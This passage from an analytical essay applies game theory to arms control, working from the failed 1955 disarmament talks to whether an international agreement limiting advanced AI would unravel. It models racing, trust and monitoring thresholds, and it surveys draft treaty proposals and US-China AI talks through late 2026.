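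On May 10, 1955, the Soviet Union presented a new disarmament proposal, and by then the two sides were close to agreeing on the main terms of a treaty. The Soviet government later announced two rounds of cuts to its armed forces, the second in May 1956. Under either theory, such concessions should have drawn concessions in return, but the negotiations failed.

Evangelista concluded from declassified American documents that the United States did not want an agreement at the time. The two countries were therefore not in a prisoner's dilemma. They were in what game theorists call Deadlock, in which at least one side would rather have both arm than have both disarm. Suppose a government values arming alone at 5, mutual armament at 3, mutual disarmament at 2 and disarming alone at 0. The formula for the repeated prisoner's dilemma gives the chance of another round that it would need in order to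 cooperate:

δ ≥ (5 − 2)/(5 − 3) = 1.5.

No probability can be greater than 1, so no relationship is long enough to sustain cooperation. Threatening to answer defection with defection doesn't help either, because this government prefers mutual defection to the treaty.

Soviet negotiators could not easily have known this. One of Evangelista's sources was a memorandum from the secretary of defense to President Eisenhower, dated June 28, 1955. The US government refused to declassify much of it in 1982 and released it in full only in July 1989. A country that expects to gain from appearing to want peace can negotiate for years without revealing that it would reject any deal.

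Other scholars had blamed the failure on American leaders' rigid image of the Soviet Union as an enemy, which would be closer to a perceptual dilemma. GRIT is meant to overcome that problem, as the opening moves in Plous's experiment did. Evangelista doubted the enemy-image explanation and stressed domestic coalitions that favored arming. The evidence about American aims is strong because it comes from internal papers. Soviet leaders' aims were harder to establish in 1990 because most of their archives were still closed.

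The lack of laboratory evidence on deadlock, in which the players prefer mutual defection to mutual cooperation, is a serious gap. Experimenters choose payoffs that make mutual cooperation the better outcome, and the money in an ultimatum game is always worth dividing. The cooperation rates in this literature therefore apply only to governments that would gain from an agreement and know that they would.

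Talks in the same period had different outcomes. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) examines three attempts at nuclear cooperation. Eisenhower's Open Skies proposal of July 1955, which would have let each superpower photograph the other's territory from the air, failed. A moratorium on nuclear tests worked from 1958 until it collapsed in 1961. An agreement on NATO nuclear sharing succeeded and led to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. CNA chose the cases to include both failures and successes, so they can't show how often rivals cooperate, but they are a reason not to treat 1955 as typical.

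### What a convincing test would need

A better experiment would first need more elites. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between elites' and the public's response to a treatment, researchers would need almost 800 elites, even if the public sample were large enough to make its own error negligible. Comparing only levels of cooperation would take about 200. LeVeck and colleagues had 102. Friedman's survey of 1,894 officials shows that larger samples are possible when military colleges build the research into their courses.

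The game would also have to resemble negotiations between states. Teams from rival countries would bargain over several weeks, with private instructions, imperfect information about violations, and colleagues at home who can reject the result. Some teams should receive payoffs that make any agreement worse for them than no agreement, so that researchers can see whether the other side recognizes Deadlock or keeps making concessions. Researchers could vary one feature at a time to find out which of the predicted effects are real. Checking that participants understood each feature would prevent the problem that Guntermann and Lenz found.

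Even then, the participants would be retired ambassadors rather than governments, so the final evidence has to come from real negotiations. Researchers could record predictions from the experiments before a round of trade or arms talks begins, then compare them with what the delegations do. For past talks, one group of historians could use internal documents to judge what each government wanted, without seeing how the talks ended, and another could code the outcomes. Otherwise researchers could too easily classify a negotiation as Deadlock just because it failed.

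## Testing the prediction that AI agreements will unravel

No agreement yet limits the development of advanced AI, so nobody can check predictions from experiments against a real case. Many people are still confident that such an agreement would fail. They expect governments to cheat from the start, or to stop complying when the most powerful systems come within reach. This prediction depends partly on what a government would gain by racing and partly on whether others would notice. Experiments on cooperation can't settle either question, but they can test whether people defect when the theory predicts they will.

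### The case for expecting collapse

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman gave an early formal version of the argument in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), which models teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team chooses a level of care, s, between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that its AI will be safe if it wins. Care slows a team down, so the winner is the team with the highest capability minus care. A team values its own safe AI at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe AI at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams.

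Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and one leads by Δ. If the leader takes care s, the follower can win only by taking less care than s − Δ, so its chance of a safe win is below s − Δ. Staying behind is worth (1 − e)s to the follower, because the leader's AI might be safe. The follower has no reason to overtake as long as

(1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ, or s ≤ Δ/e.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader can set its level of care at only 0.2, and the race ends in disaster 80% of the time. If enmity falls to 0.25, the leader can raise its level of care to 0.8, and the chance of disaster drops to 20%. Even in this model, then, the teams race more recklessly the more each would mind the other's success. Armstrong and colleagues also found that the danger can grow when teams know more about one another's capabilities, so inspectors who reveal exactly who is ahead could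 do some harm.

Dodge and Hochberg, writing for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, argue more bluntly that China favors AI arms control because it intends to cheat, while American law would make American companies comply. They add that China is behind in chips and leading AI models, so it would gain if everyone else slowed down. They point to Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union's poor record on arms control. They think the United States should deny China the technology and develop its own as fast as possible.

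They also think that cheating would be almost impossible to detect. The same AI model can draft a legal brief in the morning and a phishing campaign at noon, without any change that an inspector could see. (They disclose that Claude 4.7, an AI model, largely wrote the section containing this argument, which has no bearing on whether it is right.)

Their own policy suggests that verification may be less hopeless than this. To deny China advanced chips, the United States and its allies have to know where those chips go, and they could use the same tracking to verify a treaty. Smuggling that defeated the treaty would weaken the export ban too. Dodge and Hochberg describe a case in which Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers containing restricted chips. But inspectors would have a harder job under a treaty than under a ban, because they would also have to find out what the chips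 were computing.

The prediction is most worrying if the winner of the race gains lasting dominance or, as President Trump has put it, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). A government that gained a decisive lead by cheating would then have little retaliation to fear.

### The case for a shared interest in restraint

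Rendall and colleagues agree that a race would be dangerous, but they don't think the United States and China are bound to have one. If nobody can control a superintelligence, the country that builds it first may lose along with everyone else. Both governments would then have a strong interest in avoiding the race, as in the stag hunt that *The Manhattan Trap* describes.

They also report doubts that a lead would be decisive. James Fearon has argued that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against a superintelligence. Others expect spies to steal any breakthrough quickly. If these doubts are justified, a cheated government would still have the time and means to respond.

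Rendall and colleagues see little public sign that China is racing to build superintelligence, and warn that Americans who talk as if China is racing could provoke the race they fear. That situation would be a perceptual dilemma. But a secret program would not show up in public behavior, and a government that wanted to win would have good reason to appear not to be racing. The evidence about China's aims is therefore about as weak as the Cold War declarations were.

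A shared interest in restraint would not guarantee a workable treaty either. Rendall and colleagues question whether states would accept the monitoring a treaty would require. They also expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. They have more hope for joint research on AI safety, which could help whichever country builds superintelligence first.

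### Which parts of the argument experiments can test

The table separates the claims behind the prediction.

| Claim | What would settle it | What behavioral research can add |
|---|---|---|
| Racing pays better whatever the rival does | The value of a lead and the risk that one's own AI causes a catastrophe | What officials want, and what they think their rivals want |
| Cheating would go unnoticed | Whether inspectors can find chips and tell how they are used | How people respond to ambiguous signs of cheating |
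| A lead would be decisive | How large the lead would be and how long it would last | How people act near a known ending or when power is shifting |
| Governments will therefore defect | What governments do when they face these incentives | A direct test, though mostly with students and small sums |

Only the last claim is mainly about behavior, and its simplest form is wrong about the people studied so far. Students who knew which round was last often cooperated until near the end, though less often when the gain from cheating was large and the game was short. But participants in the AI race experiment took more risks than they would have in the safest equilibrium.

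None of this applies to a government in Deadlock, which would rather both sides race than both hold back. The 2026 survey of practitioners does not show whether they would choose mutual restraint over an American lead.

### How much trust an agreement needs

A ten-round prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 shows how strongly the answer depends on what a government loses when its rival cheats. As in the earlier reputation example, the government can defect throughout, or it can cooperate as long as its rival does and defect only in the last round. The rival either cooperates conditionally or always defects.

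| Total over ten rounds | Rival is a conditional cooperator | Rival is a constant defector |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate until the last round | 9 × 3 + 5 = 32 | 0 + 9 × 1 = 9 |
| Defect throughout | 5 + 9 × 1 = 14 | 10 × 1 = 10 |

Starting with cooperation gains 18 points against a conditional cooperator and loses 1 point against a constant defector. If p is the chance that the rival is a conditional cooperator, cooperating is the better plan when

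18p > 1 − p, or p > 1/19.

That is about 5%, so even a very suspicious government should start by cooperating.

Now suppose that being exploited once is a disaster, with a payoff of −100 instead of 0. Cooperating with a constant defector then earns −91 in total, which is 101 points worse than defecting throughout. Cooperation is the better plan only when

18p > 101(1 − p), or p > 101/119.

The government should now cooperate only if it is at least about 85% sure that its rival will. A government that puts the chance at 50% should cooperate in the first case and defect in the second, with the same opinion of its rival in both. People who disagree about AI agreements may therefore disagree more about how much harm one betrayal would do than about human nature.

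This calculation compares two plans but does not find an equilibrium. A selfish rival who foresaw the betrayal in round ten would defect before then. The calculation also assumes that the rival is one of only two types, but a real rival might cooperate for a while and then cheat.

A decisive lead makes that last possibility more likely. Raising the reward for exploiting a cooperator from 5 to 100 doesn't change either threshold, because a government collects the reward exactly once under either plan. But it increases the gain from defecting first. A government that expects its rival to defect in round ten gains 2 points by defecting in round nine if the reward is 5, and 97 if it is 100. The rival can work this out too, so a larger reward makes the rival less likely to be a conditional cooperator.

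### What monitoring changes

Monitoring can make an agreement worthwhile even if neither side becomes more trusting. Suppose inspectors have a chance m of catching a violation early enough to prevent the disaster, so that the cheated side gets 0 instead of −100. Its average payoff from being exploited is then −L, where L = 100(1 − m), and cooperating is the better plan when

p > (1 + L)/(19 + L).

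| Chance of catching a violation in time | Confidence in the rival needed |
|---|---|
| 0% | 85% |
| 50% | 74% |
| 90% | 38% |
| 95% | 25% |
| 100% | 5% |

The first half of the improvement in detection hardly helps, while the last tenth helps a great deal. An agreement could therefore unravel even if inspectors would usually catch cheating, though it isn't hopeless just because they would sometimes miss it. Inspectors who are likely to catch cheating may also deter it, which would raise p.

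Overconfidence can lead officials to err on both sides of these thresholds. With a 95% chance of detection, an official who sees only a 10% chance that the rival will reciprocate should refuse to cooperate. But when the officials in Friedman's surveys gave a statement a 10% chance of being true, it was true 32% of the time. If they misjudged rivals to the same degree, they would turn down a worthwhile agreement.

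Without monitoring, trusting a rival too much is the more dangerous mistake. The threshold for going ahead is 85% confidence in the rival's good faith, so an official who felt 90% sure would go ahead. But when Friedman's officials felt that sure, they were right far less than 85% of the time.

### Monitoring and punishment in a draft treaty

The most detailed proposals rely heavily on monitoring. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organization that wants governments to halt progress toward superintelligence, potentially for decades.

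The draft would ban training any AI model with more than 10²⁴ calculations, about a quarter of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model. Training with more than 10²² calculations would require approval and monitoring. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which were worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept at a monitored site. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips. Governments would search for hidden chips using intelligence agencies, electricity records, surprise inspections and whistleblowers.

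The United States and China could each check compliance independently, which makes sense when neither trusts the other. Scher and colleagues argue that verification is practical because advanced AI needs thousands of expensive, specialized chips. Dodge and Hochberg are right that an inspector can't tell from outside a data center what its computers are doing, but this proposal puts inspectors inside. The proposal would also restrict some research, which is harder to monitor because a few people working on an algorithm are much easier to hide than a building full of chips.

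Ambiguous evidence would remain a problem. A sudden rise in a data center's electricity use might come from banned training or from something harmless. Officials' bias toward believing a statement could make them see cheating where there is none. The Amsterdam representatives handled similar doubts badly. It would help if the parties agreed in advance to inspect a suspicious site before anyone imposed a penalty.

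Scher and colleagues propose punishing violations with sanctions, visa bans and, if necessary, action to disrupt a superintelligence project. A coalition led by the two strongest AI powers could use these tools against a smaller country, but it would be much harder for the two powers to use them against each other. The United States and China would be the first members of the council that governs the agreement, so if one accused the other, the original council would have no neutral member to break the tie. An attack on a rival's data centers could also start a war between nuclear powers.

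Competition could also lead governments to punish rivals unfairly. A government competing for leadership in AI might accuse a rival that had kept its word, much as Swiss officers competing for a bonus punished outsiders who had cooperated. Independent evidence would make false accusations harder, though it would not remove the temptation to make them.

A limit on training also stops the leader but lets the follower keep improving until it reaches the same limit. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan gives up the American lead. American negotiators would then resemble the declining player in the preventive war experiment, who needed compensation that the rising player could not later take back. If the agreement preserved the lead, Chinese negotiators might see it as the kind of low offer that elites reject more readily than students.

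### How an agreement might end

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) examines what should happen when governments want to relax a limit or leave the agreement. None of the earlier weapons and environmental treaties Finke surveyed gives specific conditions for ending the whole agreement. Most only describe how a single country can withdraw.

Finke recommends a fixed initial period. An organization created at the start of this period would specify the conditions for safe AI development. Governments would then raise the limit in steps as those conditions were met. A country could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances, with a suggested notice period of four months.

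A fixed expiry date creates something like a known last round. Finke warns that developers who expect no renewal could spend the final months preparing to expand, much as students defected in the last few rounds. Raising the limit gradually should weaken this effect, because a country could gain less by being ready on any one day. But companies would have a strong incentive to meet the conditions on paper without making their systems safe.

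Withdrawal with notice is much less harmful than secret cheating. If the other side has time to respond, the result is closer to mutual defection, worth 1 in the example, than to a loss of 100. Finke chose a four-month notice period because the fastest large AI data center so far took four months to build. Members could then respond if a country outside the agreement began to catch up.

A four-month notice period may be too short to protect members from each other. A government planning to race could secure its electricity supply and put up the buildings before giving notice. Roughly seven in ten of the 86 international agreements in an earlier study have longer notice periods. But a longer period would make joining riskier, and Finke argues that a country is more likely to violate an agreement that leaves it too little freedom.

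Finke assumes that no member could switch off another's computers, so a member's main reason to comply would be to protect its reputation. That reason is weak for a country that expects AI to make it so powerful that it no longer needs partners. Some researchers have proposed giving members keys to one another's AI infrastructure, so that each could halt the others' development. Members could then retaliate immediately, but each would have to trust its rivals not to use their keys in an unrelated dispute.

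### Where talks stood in December 2026

The United States and China are discussing AI risks, but none of the measures they have announced limits how powerful a system either may build. During President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September, the two governments agreed to hold an AI dialogue and set up a channel for reporting incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). Trump was reluctant at the time to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

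Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 10 that the dialogue would include sharing methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes an agreement on minimum guardrails for AI safety but gives no detail about what they require. The same day, Trump opposed global rules on AI while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

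Bessent said afterward that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also reports that the US Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips that same week. The two presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

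The pledge on military decisions is a poor test of whether rivals can cooperate. Neither government is tempted to break it if each wants its own commanders to stay in control whatever the other does. If automation offers a military advantage, both would be tempted, but outsiders would find it very hard to check whether a human had approved an attack.

The incident channel could reveal more. A government that reports a dangerous failure in one of its own systems embarrasses itself and may give away something about its capabilities, so an honest report would be a modestly costly signal. Each side could also learn how the other behaves without risking much. But public statements had not explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Even if the channel works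 well, the governments might still refuse to limit their most valuable systems.

In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) (roughly, "What should the China-US AI dialogue discuss next?"), Gilad Abiri proposes extending the talks to what developers must do before they release a system. Such rules would slow companies down, so they would test the two governments' willingness to cooperate more than exchanging warnings does.

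On November 30, Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a broader agreement, the "Manchester Compact". In *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office described a compact covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI. It is still a proposal, and how far it restrained anyone would depend largely on who carried out the checks and what happened to a country that failed them.

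Evidence that AI agreements unravel would have to come from one already in force, for example if its members secretly exceeded its limits or began preparing to race as its expiry date approached. The lack of a treaty limiting AI does not show that one would unravel, because governments may fail to agree when one of them prefers to race, when they can't settle on fair terms, or when they have only just started talking. The new chip restrictions don't show it either, since a government might impose them to win a race or to protect itself from a rival it distrusts.
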